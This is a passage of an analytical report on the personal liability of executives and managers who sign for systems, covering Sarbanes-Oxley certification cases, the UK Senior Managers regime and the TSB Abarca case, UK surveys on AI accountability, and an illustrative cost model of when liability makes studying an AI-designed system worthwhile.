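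A kitchen appliance maker might have a factory in Poland with 4,000 returned dishwashers that nobody will buy but that the books still value at full price. The factory accountant signs a certificate to the country manager, who signs one to the head of the European division, who signs one to the chief financial officer. If the accountant's form contains the question "Have you reduced the value of stock you cannot sell?", she has to correct the books, admit that she hasn't, or lie. Her answer may well start a discussion that reaches head office. If the form says only "I am aware of no material misstatement", she can sign it with a fairly clear conscience, since 4,000 dishwashers are immaterial to a group that sells ten million. If thirty factories reason the same way, the errors add up to a material amount, though no manager signed anything false.

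The chief executive then knows at first hand only that the certificates came in, that the report reads sensibly, and perhaps that a few managers had to explain themselves. The SEC recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what information is important enough to disclose, so he may also have heard its members argue. Nobody expects him to have checked the underlying figures himself. Engebretson and Meier cite the objection that an officer may be unable to know that nothing improper is happening at a distant operation.

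This kind of chain depends on the person at the bottom having seen the facts. If an AI system values the inventory, the factory accountant may be able to certify only that the system ran and reported no errors, and everyone above her passes on that assurance. The officers could still sign certificates with the same wording.

Sub-certification also does not help when the people who sign are the ones cheating. Zito describes the SEC's case against Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company that had exploited a loophole in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Medicare paid hospitals extra for treating extremely sick patients. According to the SEC, Tenet raised its gross revenues by 118% while its costs rose by only 16.5%, and did not tell investors where the extra payments came from. When an industry analyst worked out the source, Tenet lost about half its market value, or $11.3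 billion. The accused executives had all signed sub-certificates. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

Zito found that by 2007 the SEC had never based a certification case on an inaccurate sub-certificate, and he doubted that a chief executive could escape liability by pointing to many of them. Sub-certificates may help to show that controls existed, but they do little to protect an officer who had other reasons to be suspicious.

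### Scrushy, Jensen and the fault standard

HealthSouth, the largest American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was an early test of the criminal penalties. Lacey and colleagues report that the company was accused of adding at least $1.4 billion of nonexistent earnings to its profits since 1999 and inflating its assets by $800 million, while executives showed false ledgers to the auditor. Prosecutors charged the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification among other crimes. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had carried out the fraud without his knowledge, and a jury acquitted him in June 2005.

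An acquittal shows only that the jurors were not sure of his guilt. But the case shows how hard it is for prosecutors to prove that a defendant acted knowingly. The usual evidence is testimony from subordinates, who often stand to get shorter sentences by blaming their boss.

Shareholders suing for fraud have also tried to use the certificates. Their case can proceed only if they present facts that strongly suggest intent or severe recklessness, and some argued that an officer's certification of false accounts was enough. Zito reports that federal appeals courts rejected this argument in 2006 and 2007. In a case against NDC Health, the Eleventh Circuit held that a certificate is evidence of wrongdoing only if the signer had reason to know of the errors, or should have suspected them because of glaring irregularities. Otherwise, the court reasoned, any accounting mistake by a public company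 would prove that its officers had acted with intent. A district court in Washington State accepted that the act made it somewhat more reasonable to treat an officer who avoided learning about problems as deliberately reckless, but it dismissed the complaint because the shareholders still needed facts about this particular officer's state of mind.

The SEC faces a lower barrier than prosecutors or shareholders when it enforces the certification rule, but it is unclear how low. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not settle the question in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a case about the former officers of a water-treatment company. It did hold that the SEC can act against officers who sign false certificates as well as those who sign none. The court also said, in a passage quoted by the legal website JD Supra, that it is not enough for officers to sign "without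 a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate".

That sounds like a duty to check before signing. But the majority declined to decide what state of mind the SEC must prove, while citing an earlier decision by another appeals court that suggested the SEC need not prove any. A concurring judge would have required knowledge of the falsehood, or at least recklessness about it. Zito had read section 302 as implying liability without any fault, while other lawyers think the test is carelessness. These readings have very different consequences for a chief executive deciding how hard to question a division head.

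The same court ruled more clearly on pay, holding that officers must return their bonuses under section 304 even if someone else committed the misconduct behind the restatement. Because the penalty doesn't depend on personal fault, officers have a reason to find problems they could otherwise have truthfully denied knowing about. The penalty is limited to a year's variable pay and share profits, and it applies only when the company has to restate its accounts.

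### How often the SEC has used the rule

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, examined the SEC's record on officer certification since the act. According to their summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 accusing chief executives or chief financial officers of breaking the certification rule. In the financial years 2023 and 2024 alone, it brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds.

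The SEC almost always added certification claims to a fraud case. Steinberg and Steinberg found only one action in more than twenty years in which the SEC accused an officer of knowing misconduct under the certification rule and nothing else, and none that rested on carelessness alone. The SEC has settled many certification claims on the basis of negligence, but if an officer refuses to settle, it adds a fraud claim. Most of the officers it pursued ran very small public companies, and Steinberg and Steinberg call enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent".

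Officers who committed fraud already faced serious penalties under older law, so the certification claim adds little when the SEC can prove fraud. It would add more against officers who signed without looking, because they cannot be charged with fraud. Steinberg and Steinberg believe that the rule covers negligence, and describe these cases as "low hanging fruit" that the SEC has chosen to leave. Their count supports the claim that the SEC has almost never used this power, but it cannot show how many officers deserved punishment, because nobody knows how many signed carelessly.

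Zito saw the same pattern in 2007, when the act was five years old, so it isn't limited to one SEC leadership. He thought the SEC had no interest in playing "gotcha" over technical errors. That restraint is defensible, because if every honest mistake in the accounts led to a lawsuit, capable people might avoid the job or demand much higher pay. But the SEC could pursue the worst carelessness without pursuing every error, as state boards do with engineers.

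### What researchers have measured

Griffin and Lont looked for an effect in share prices. If investors learned something important from the new rules, prices should have moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of the act and each company's first certified filing. The researchers subtracted the market's return from each company's daily return and ignored the sign. If the market rose by 1% and a company's shares fell by 2%, they recorded a movement of 3%. They divided this by a measure of how much the company's returns varied on ordinary days, and compared the results with those for the same companies in earlier years.

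Griffin and Lont found larger movements on all the dates, after allowing for earnings announcements. An earlier study of the same companies, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, had found nothing unusual around the certification filings and concluded that investors either did not care or had expected the news. Griffin and Lont replied that the earlier study had compared companies that filed on time with companies that were merely late, and had included the days of interest in its measure of normal movement.

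Even if Griffin and Lont are right, larger price movements are not in themselves a benefit. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost, especially at smaller companies. He expected prices to become steadier in the long run if the information improved, but his data ended too early to test this. The 2003 paper was a preliminary draft.

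Comparing accounts from before and after 2002 would be more relevant, but it could not separate the effect of certification from that of other changes. The same act introduced section 404, new criminal penalties, a new regulator for auditors and limits on the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, collapsed in the same year, which must have frightened other auditors. Engebretson and Meier point out that fraud is also hard to count, because companies do not announce it and it can go unnoticed for years.

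They therefore sent 1,600 questionnaires to bankers, financial analysts, public accountants, internal auditors and accounting teachers, and received 308 usable replies. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). All five groups tended to disagree that certification would ensure reports free of material falsehoods, with average ratings between 3.51 and 3.95. They tended to agree that officers cannot know what is happening in all their operations (2.31 to 2.84).

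The word "ensure" sets a high standard, since no rule eliminates fraud. The groups differed more over whether certification made companies better at spotting risks and more conscious of their controls. Internal auditors agreed most, with an average of 2.27, while bankers averaged 2.96, close to neutral. Only the bankers leaned clearly towards the view that the costs outweighed the benefits. Every group except the accounting teachers agreed most strongly with the statement that officers would find new ways to protect their personal wealth from liability. The teachers also agreed with it, at 2.43, but agreed slightly more that certification would comfort investors and improve control.

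The survey did not include chief executives or finance chiefs, so it provides little evidence of what officers did differently. Internal auditors have seen more of officers' conduct than bankers have, but they have a stake in the answer. Engebretson and Meier suggest that the act gave internal auditors the power to insist on controls they had been recommending for decades.

Pozner and colleagues studied whether companies that restated their accounts replaced their chief executive or chief financial officer within a year. They started with 2,309 restatements announced between January 1997 and June 2006, had complete data on 752 of them from 410 companies, and used only the first from each company. They compared companies that had to comply with section 404 with those below the $75 million threshold. Legislators had chosen the threshold more or less arbitrarily, so companies on either side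 of it were otherwise similar.

After the act, companies bound by section 404 became 26% less likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, and exempt companies became 45% more likely to do so. The researchers found no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the accounts but whose departure attracts less attention. They concluded that investors assumed a company under strict rules was well run, so its board felt less pressure to replace the chief executive as a public gesture, while exempt companies had to show in some other way that they were serious.

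If this is right, a demanding rule can protect the people it was meant to hold accountable. The study does not show that officer certification has this effect, because executives on both sides of the threshold signed the same certificates. The difference was the outside review of controls. A less cynical explanation may be that these reviews uncover honest mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and a board has less reason to dismiss a chief executive over those.

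### Questions asked before signing

Defenders of certification can argue that prosecutions are the wrong measure of its effect. Suppose a chief financial officer, two days before signing, asks why the Polish factory's stock of dishwashers has grown while its sales have fallen. The division head looks into it and writes off the dishwashers. The company publishes accurate accounts, the SEC has nothing to investigate, and no database records the conversation. The SEC thought investors had lost confidence partly because they believed officers paid too little attention to their companies' reports. It expected certification to make officers spend more time on the reports and to lead companies to strengthen weak controls.

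The internal auditors' answers fit this account. The threat of penalties in sections 304 and 906 fits it too, since officers can fear a penalty that the government has rarely imposed. That fear is likely to fade as officers and their lawyers learn how seldom the SEC brings a case. Steinberg and Steinberg expect reports to become more accurate only if the SEC enforces the rule against large and small companies alike.

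A small number of cases could mean that officers are careful or that nobody is checking, and the SEC's records don't show which. The SEC could find out by choosing officers at random and asking what they read, whom they questioned and what they changed before signing. Instead, it has usually examined whether a certificate was true only after finding signs of fraud, when officers have a strong reason to say their review was thorough.

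## What must a senior manager in a UK financial firm know about the systems they answer for?

British law requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules, but it does not list what they must know. Managers have to decide how much they need to understand, and a regulator judges the steps they took, usually after something has gone wrong. An American finance chief signs a statement with fixed wording four times a year, whereas a senior manager in a British bank answers for an area such as lending or computer systems all year round, whether or not they sign anything about it.

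### Approval, certificates and conduct rules

Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and large banks answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks, insurers and major investment firms sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

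Parliament put detailed requirements into the legislation because confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the finance ministry's response to a consultation on changing the regime. The regime followed the Parliamentary Commission's criticism of the previous system, and it begins by dividing responsibility for the firm among its senior managers. In a bank, a map shows how their statements of responsibilities fit together. A vague statement would let a manager argue later that a failure was a colleague's responsibility.

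Before someone takes up one of these posts, the firm must be satisfied that they are "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and then get a regulator's approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026) reports that the PRA cut its median time for these decisions from 62 days to 28 within a year. Approval concerns the person's record and experience, so a regulator that has approved a bank's head of technology has not checked whether they understand the bank's payment system.

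Certification covers staff below senior manager level who could seriously harm the firm or its customers, such as mortgage advisers and people who approve the use of a trading algorithm. The firm itself vets and certifies each of them every year. Firms with many such staff told HM Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced a culture of personal accountability among people who were not senior managers.

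The conduct rules apply to most people who work in a financial firm and require them, among other things, to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, make sure it complies with regulation, and delegate only to an appropriate person whose work they then oversee. They must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about.

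### Who has to prove what

The Commission wanted to stop bankers from benefiting from their ignorance, and Parliament at first went a long way towards doing so. Under the Banking Reform Act of 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the regulator could have held the responsible senior manager guilty of misconduct unless the manager proved they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers who had asked no questions and kept no records would have had nothing to offer in their defence.

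Parliament replaced this rule in 2016, before any regulator had used it. The government was preparing to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and considered the rule disproportionate for them. Lawyers had also questioned whether it was compatible with the right to be presumed innocent. Opponents said the government had given way to the banks.

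Under the replacement, the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it. A manager without records is at less risk than under the 2013 rule, but the regulator can still ask why a careful person would have kept none.

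The fault standard is therefore close to carelessness. The regulator need not show that the manager knew of the breach, but the breach alone does not prove the manager's guilt. The PRA considers how long the manager had been in the post and how much time they had to act. A British manager who inherits an old computer system can run it from the first day and gets some time to learn about it, whereas an engineer in Alabama who takes over a colleague's design must redo the reasoning behind it before sealing it.

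### TSB's move to a new computer system

The clearest guide to what a manager should find out about a system is the Prudential Regulation Authority's case against Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the retail bank TSB. The formal decision, the *Final Notice* (2023), sets out what he relied on and why it was not enough.

Lloyds Banking Group made TSB an independent bank in 2014, but TSB still ran on Lloyds' computers and could do so for up to ten years. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB's services onto a version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build, test and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015, so probably few people at TSB knew the supplier better.

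His statement of responsibilities and other bank documents made him responsible for building and carrying out the move and for the relationship with SABIS. He was also the named owner of the risk that the move would disrupt the bank's services. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, 11 of which provided critical or important functions. TSB had no contracts with these suppliers and depended on SABIS to supervise them.

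The move was due in November 2017. Abarca helped get it postponed that September, when the bank was clearly not ready, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB always intended to wait until it was. The new plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 the bank's risk department warned that an April date would make it hard to avoid running more of the tests in parallel, which went against principles the bank had adopted to limit risk.

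TSB had also seen some of SABIS's work, because a few services, including cash machines and the mobile app, had already moved. The problems with them were serious enough that Abarca and other executives reported on them in October 2017. Some of the failures came from defects that testing had missed, and recovery was too slow. In another report that month, the board was told that TSB still could not understand its exposure to the risks of the whole service SABIS would provide, including the parts provided by SABIS's own suppliers.

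### The supplier's letter

Less than three weeks before the move, Abarca asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS replied by letter on 5 April 2018. It gave some test results, said others were still to come, and added that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had also asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm they were ready, and said three had done so. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds final notice that TSB was leaving.

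TSB required each of its top executives to attest that their own part of the bank was ready. The attestations were identical except for an extra paragraph in Abarca's, where he wrote that SABIS was prepared, that SABIS had confirmed this to him, and that "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The attestations went to the board in a 972-page memo. SABIS's confirmation letter was not in any of the board's papers, so the directors depended on his paragraph.

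Abarca's attestation was like that of a lift inspector who signs only that the manufacturer has supplied a test report, except that Abarca also vouched for SABIS's confirmation. The PRA found that the confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation. All but one came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. The paragraph repeated SABIS's expectation that it would be ready, and the only step it mentioned SABIS taking to perform its contract was sending the confirmation.

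TSB moved its customers' data off Lloyds' system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did equipment in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. Once the data had moved, returning to Lloyds' system was practically impossible.

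### What he should have asked

The PRA's criticisms of Abarca all concern questions that a manager could put to a supplier. It did not expect him to read the code or find the configuration faults himself.

His simplest option was to ask for a new letter. The outstanding tests finished on 17 April, the date on his attestation and the day before the board's decision. He did not ask SABIS or its suppliers for an updated formal confirmation, so he was relying on what SABIS had expected twelve days earlier.

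Abarca could also have asked what lay behind the confirmations from SABIS's suppliers. A company asked to confirm its readiness by the next day has every reason to answer positively. He relied on SABIS having received these statements and did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He also needed to know whether SABIS tested and monitored its suppliers properly, which SABIS had admitted was a weak point. The suppliers' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA said that relying on this was not enough.

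After the trouble with the early services, TSB also never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. If Abarca had asked why testing had missed the defects in those services, he might have learned whether it could miss defects in the rest of the system too.

TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. Abarca also knew the supplier from having run it, but the PRA punished him for not testing what it told him. A manager who knows a system's makers well may be more inclined to believe them.

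The case is a limited guide. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The PRA concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but its notice does not show that better questions would have uncovered the specific faults that caused it. The PRA also judged only whether his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post, so careful managers could still act differently from one another.

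The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the previous tax year, and cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. TSB had already paid the PRA and the FCA a combined £48.65 million, according to the PRA's announcement. The regulators' rules prevent a firm from paying an employee's fine, so Abarca had to pay it himself. It came to a little over a tenth of one year's income, five years after the event.

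### The wider record

Denis O'Connor, writing for the legal publisher i-law, called this a relatively rare example of action against an individual under the regime. The best-known earlier case did not involve computer systems. In 2018 the PRA and FCA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. Staley had acted badly himself, which is easier to prove than a failure to ask enough questions. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can also face up to seven years in prison under a separate criminal offence.

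With so few cases, regulators have relied more on what firms report about the regime. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, most of the firms and managers surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. *PS12/26* similarly says that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer. These are the opinions of people with an interest in appearing responsible, and the financial system had changed in many other ways since the crisis. The opinions are still useful evidence, because firms have little reason to praise rules that cost them money.

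### The reforms of April 2026

HM Treasury concluded from ten years of experience that several of the legislation's requirements no longer benefit governance or conduct. The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability strong. They have split the work into two phases because much of it needs an act of Parliament.

Most of the PRA's first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can now use a stand-in while it prepares an application, as long as it applies within twelve weeks. Previously it needed the regulator's decision within that time. The stand-in must obey the senior managers' conduct rules. Firms may also submit updated statements of responsibilities every six months instead of after each change, and need to send only the latest version.

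The larger changes need legislation, which the government has promised when parliamentary time allows. It intends to remove certification and its compulsory yearly renewal from the statute and let regulators design something lighter. For some senior posts, a firm would check the candidate itself and notify the regulator without seeking approval. The detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities would move from the statute to the regulators' rules. HM Treasury received 58 responses to its consultation from financial firms, trade associations, consumer representatives and members of the public. It reported broad support for the direction of the changes, though a minority feared that firms would make unsuitable appointments under pressure from a parent company.

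Losing the yearly certificate matters little for whether managers understand their systems, because it attests to a person's suitability and firms had come to treat it as paperwork. The statement of responsibilities matters much more. The PRA could act against Abarca because documents named him as responsible for SABIS and for the move. If future rules allowed vaguer statements or long gaps between updates, a regulator would find it harder to show whose job it had been to ask the questions.

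### Who answers for AI

The regulators raised the idea of a senior management post for AI in a 2022 discussion paper but have not created one. Most firms that responded thought the existing posts were enough. Responsibility for an AI system is therefore divided among existing managers according to their roles. A bank's head of lending answers for a system that scores loan applications, while the head of operations usually answers for the technology it runs on and the chief risk officer for the controls around it. Dividing responsibility makes it harder to hold any one person accountable for a failure, which is known as the problem of many hands. A single AI chief would be easier to identify, but would have to answer for systems in departments that other managers run.

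In 2023 the PRA set out principles for managing models, the quantitative methods that turn data into the estimates and scores a bank uses in its decisions. The principles, known as SS1/23, are expectations rather than binding rules. The PRA expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing models, including keeping a list of them and having people independent of the developers validate them. The manager is responsible for a sound process but is not required to understand each model. The principles apply to any technology but deliberately cover features that matter for AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The article also reports that the PRA planned refinements for 2026, and that firms wanted practical guidance and closer scrutiny of models bought from suppliers.

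In a January 2026 report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee also asked the FCA for guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI, including who should answer for harm, and criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened with the technology. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

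In July the Mills Review examined how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is building six of the review's seven recommendations into work already under way. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI systems.

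The summary in the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) gives one example of good practice as senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seeking information and expertise where they need it. Other good firms kept human oversight meaningful rather than a formality. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so nobody had a clear route for raising problems.

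The summary refers to understanding the risks of AI, not how the AI works. Firms can reasonably object that nobody can follow the inner workings of a large language model, and that a law requiring managers to do so would amount to a ban. The FCA seems to accept part of this. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of the publication, reports that the FCA acknowledges firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail. But that passage concerns what firms tell consumers, so it would be rash for a manager to treat it as permission not to investigate.

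The publication creates no new obligations, but a firm should expect to have to say who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the examples shed little light on what the regulators expect (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The phrase about reasonable steps supports his complaint, because it requires a head of lending to have some understanding of the scoring system's risks but leaves open how much. If the guidance were more precise, though, managers might do only what it listed.

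### What firms say they understand

The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. They have asked about both who is responsible for AI and how well firms understand it, so the surveys are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether naming a responsible person leads to understanding.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were already using AI, and that about a third of the uses relied on outside suppliers. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The technology news site Digit reported that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework. It also reported that, of the firms that used AI or planned to, 34% said they completely understood the technologies they used and 46% said they only partially understood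 them. The Bank attributed the partial understanding to firms' use of other companies' models.

If both answers came from roughly the same group of firms, at least half had an accountable person but not complete understanding, since 84% had an accountable person and only 34% had complete understanding. The accountability was also less clear than the 84% suggests. In 72% of firms, executives shared responsibility for particular uses of AI, and most firms counted three or more accountable people or bodies.

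The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. Most firms had formal accountability structures, usually with business leaders and executives responsible for AI systems and their outputs. For systems developed in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with only 24% for systems from outside suppliers. For the bought-in systems that firms rated most important, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

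Both surveys found that formal responsibility was widespread but understanding was weaker, especially where firms bought AI from outside suppliers. These suppliers now provide 39% of reported systems and 53% of the most important ones, so the weaker understanding affects a growing share of the systems managers answer for.

The figures don't show that understanding fell between the surveys. In 2024 firms rated how well they understood their AI, while in 2026 they reported what they relied on, and a firm might rely on a supplier's assurance while knowing the system fairly well. The mix of respondents also changed, and most of the detailed 2026 findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The figure of 84% appears in both surveys with different meanings, and in 2026 it was the share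 of firms with a central forum for governing AI or the risks of models.

Firms also judged their own understanding, and nobody tested whether the responsible manager could explain a system or find a fault in it. The person accountable for AI need not be a senior manager approved by a regulator.

The lack of a comparison group is a more basic problem. The surveyed firms mostly work under the same regime, so their answers cannot show how little they would understand without it. A cautious manager may also have turned down a system because nobody could explain it, and a survey of the AI that firms do use would miss that decision. Respondents named limited transparency among the main constraints on adopting AI, which suggests such caution. In most firms with AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, the agents only supported people's decisions. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.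 These firms may be holding back partly because named people would answer for the result, but they also have commercial reasons to avoid expensive mistakes.

### Applying the TSB case to bought-in AI

For their most important bought-in AI, 81% of firms rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts, which are much the same kinds of evidence that Abarca had. The PRA objected to his accepting a supplier's word without further investigation or challenge, not to his using it at all. The published summaries do not make clear how far these firms investigate the assurances they receive.

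Suppose a small mortgage lender buys an AI system to score applicants, and the supplier writes that the system is accurate and fair. If the head of lending follows the PRA's reasoning, she asks which tests the supplier ran, on whose applications, and what remains unfinished. She also asks how the system performed at other lenders and what went wrong there. If the supplier rents its underlying model from a larger company, she asks how it checks that company, as Abarca should have asked SABIS. She then gives her board the answers and her opinion of them.

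AI makes it easier to repeat one of Abarca's mistakes, relying on an outdated assurance from a supplier. SABIS's letter went out of date in twelve days because testing continued. A supplier can change an AI model every few months, and each change can make earlier assurances obsolete. Firms in the 2026 survey reported approving and reviewing systems before introducing them much more often than monitoring them afterwards. The FCA has said that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses under its existing rules on major incidents, which may reveal some problems before they become disasters.

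A small lender may not get its answers, because its suppliers are much larger than it is. The three biggest providers of access to AI models account for 54% of the relationships firms reported. Lewis Silkin notes that firms negotiating AI contracts increasingly ask for rights to audit the supplier and for information about training data and the model's behaviour. If the supplier refuses, the head of lending can test the system on past applications whose outcomes she knows, or decide not to buy it. The regulators have probably not yet fined a senior manager over an AI system, so she can only guess which of these steps they would treat as the minimum.

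## When does personal liability make it worthwhile to understand?

The threat of a penalty gives a signatory a reason to study a system only if studying lowers the expected penalty by enough to justify the effort. A simple model, with figures invented for illustration, shows how hard that condition is to meet.

### An engineer with a choice

Suppose a city asks an engineer to sign off each year on the control software of its water-treatment plant, which an AI mostly designed. Studying the software properly would take $60,000 worth of her time. If she signs without studying it, the plant has a 2% chance of a serious failure that year. If she studies it first, she will find some of the faults, and the chance falls to 1%. After a serious failure, there is a 10% chance that the authorities pursue her, in which case she loses $500,000 in fines, legal fees and income.

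Without studying, her expected penalty is 2% of 10% of $500,000, or $1,000. Studying reduces it to $500, so she would spend $60,000 to save $500. If the authorities pursued her after every failure and she lost $5 million each time, studying would reduce her expected penalty from $100,000 to $50,000. That saving would still be less than the $60,000 cost.

The city would want her to study. If a serious failure causes $20 million in harm, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $200,000, more than three times what the study costs.

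Now suppose the authorities audit one signature in ten, chosen at random each year. They ask the engineer to explain how the software works and to show what she checked. If she cannot, she loses $1 million, even if the plant has run perfectly. Signing without studying then has an expected penalty of $100,000, so studying is worthwhile.

The audit works better than a penalty for failure because it checks directly whether the engineer studied, while failure is only weak evidence that she didn't. A careless engineer avoids failure in 98 years out of 100 and a careful one in 99, so a penalty for failure would fall on the careless engineer in only one more year per 100.

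### Changing the numbers

The engineer has a financial reason to understand the design only if more than 6% of signatures are audited. At one in twenty, the expected penalty is $50,000 and she goes back to signing without understanding. She must also have $1 million to lose. If a fine could take only $400,000 from her, auditing one signature in ten would make the expected penalty $40,000, below the $60,000 needed, though losing her licence might make up the difference.

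Auditors must also be able to tell real study from an imitation. Suppose the engineer could spend $15,000 on an impressive file of test reports that she has not understood, and auditors would detect this 30% of the time. Her expected penalty would be $30,000, for a total expected cost of $45,000, which is less than the cost of studying. Studying would be cheaper only if auditors caught more than 45% of such files.

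Penalties after a failure can be enough to make an examination worthwhile when it is cheap or when an unexamined system is very likely to fail. For example, suppose checking a lift brake costs an inspector $1,000 of her time and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If she is certain to lose $500,000 after any accident, the check saves her $5,000 on average, so she will do it. Penalties are less likely to be enough when a system is expensive to study and usually works, as with much of what AI now designs.

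If the employer pays for the study, the engineer's only reason to avoid it might be a quarrel with her manager about the delay. If she would pay $5,000 to avoid that quarrel, a saving of $500 still won't persuade her to study the system, but a saving of $50,000 will. Risk aversion changes the result only a little. Someone with $1 million and logarithmic utility, which economists often assume, would pay about $700 rather than $500 for the small reduction in risk in the first example. The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which probably explain why many engineers study systems anyway.

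Economists have reached a more optimistic result. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises work from 1992 by Steven Shavell and Louis Kaplow showing that people who must pay for all the harm they cause, regardless of fault, have the right incentive to learn about the risks. In the example, studying would save the engineer $200,000 if she always paid the full $20 million. But she doesn't have $20 million, and few individuals who sign for large systems could pay for the damage those systems can cause.

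### Three fault standards compared

In the first example, the authorities could punish the engineer after a failure whether or not she had studied. Studying has a different value under other fault standards. The table uses the harsher version of the example, in which the authorities are certain to pursue her and the loss is $5 million.

| What the authorities must show | Expected penalty without studying | Expected penalty after studying | Saving from studying |
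|---|---|---|---|
| She knew of the fault | $0 | $0, if she acts on what she finds | $0 |
| She was careless | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Only that the plant failed | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Under a carelessness standard, studying is worthwhile in the harsher version of the example, because an engineer who took proper care owes nothing even if the plant fails. Kaplow and Shavell thought this rule could give people too much reason to investigate, since taking care lets them avoid the whole penalty, not just the part their care prevents. With the original 10% chance of pursuit and $500,000 loss, however, the saving is only $1,000.

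### Knowledge and wilful blindness

Under a knowledge standard, the engineer is safer not studying the system. If she finds a fault that the city won't repair, she must either refuse to sign or become punishable.

American courts partly close this gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court reasoned that people who know enough to blind themselves to the proof of certain facts "in effect have actual knowledge of those facts", as quoted by the law firm Day Pitney. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) says the test could apply to every federal crime that requires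 knowledge.

The Court meant the test to be harder to meet than recklessness or carelessness. It would apply to a lift inspector who has heard the brake grinding and tells the mechanic not to send his report, but not to one who has heard nothing, assumes the brake is sound and stays in her car. Most people who sign for an AI's work without reading it are probably like the second inspector. They expect the work to be right, so they don't believe a fault is highly probable, and they don't need to take deliberate action to avoid finding one.

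A lower standard of fault would reach more executives. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a comment in an American law review, argued in 2003 that Congress should extend the criminal penalties for false certificates to reckless executives, meaning those who ignore a risk they know about. It predicted that this would make reports more accurate at a lower total cost. Executives who never noticed the risk would still escape these penalties.

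### Carelessness depends on the neighbours

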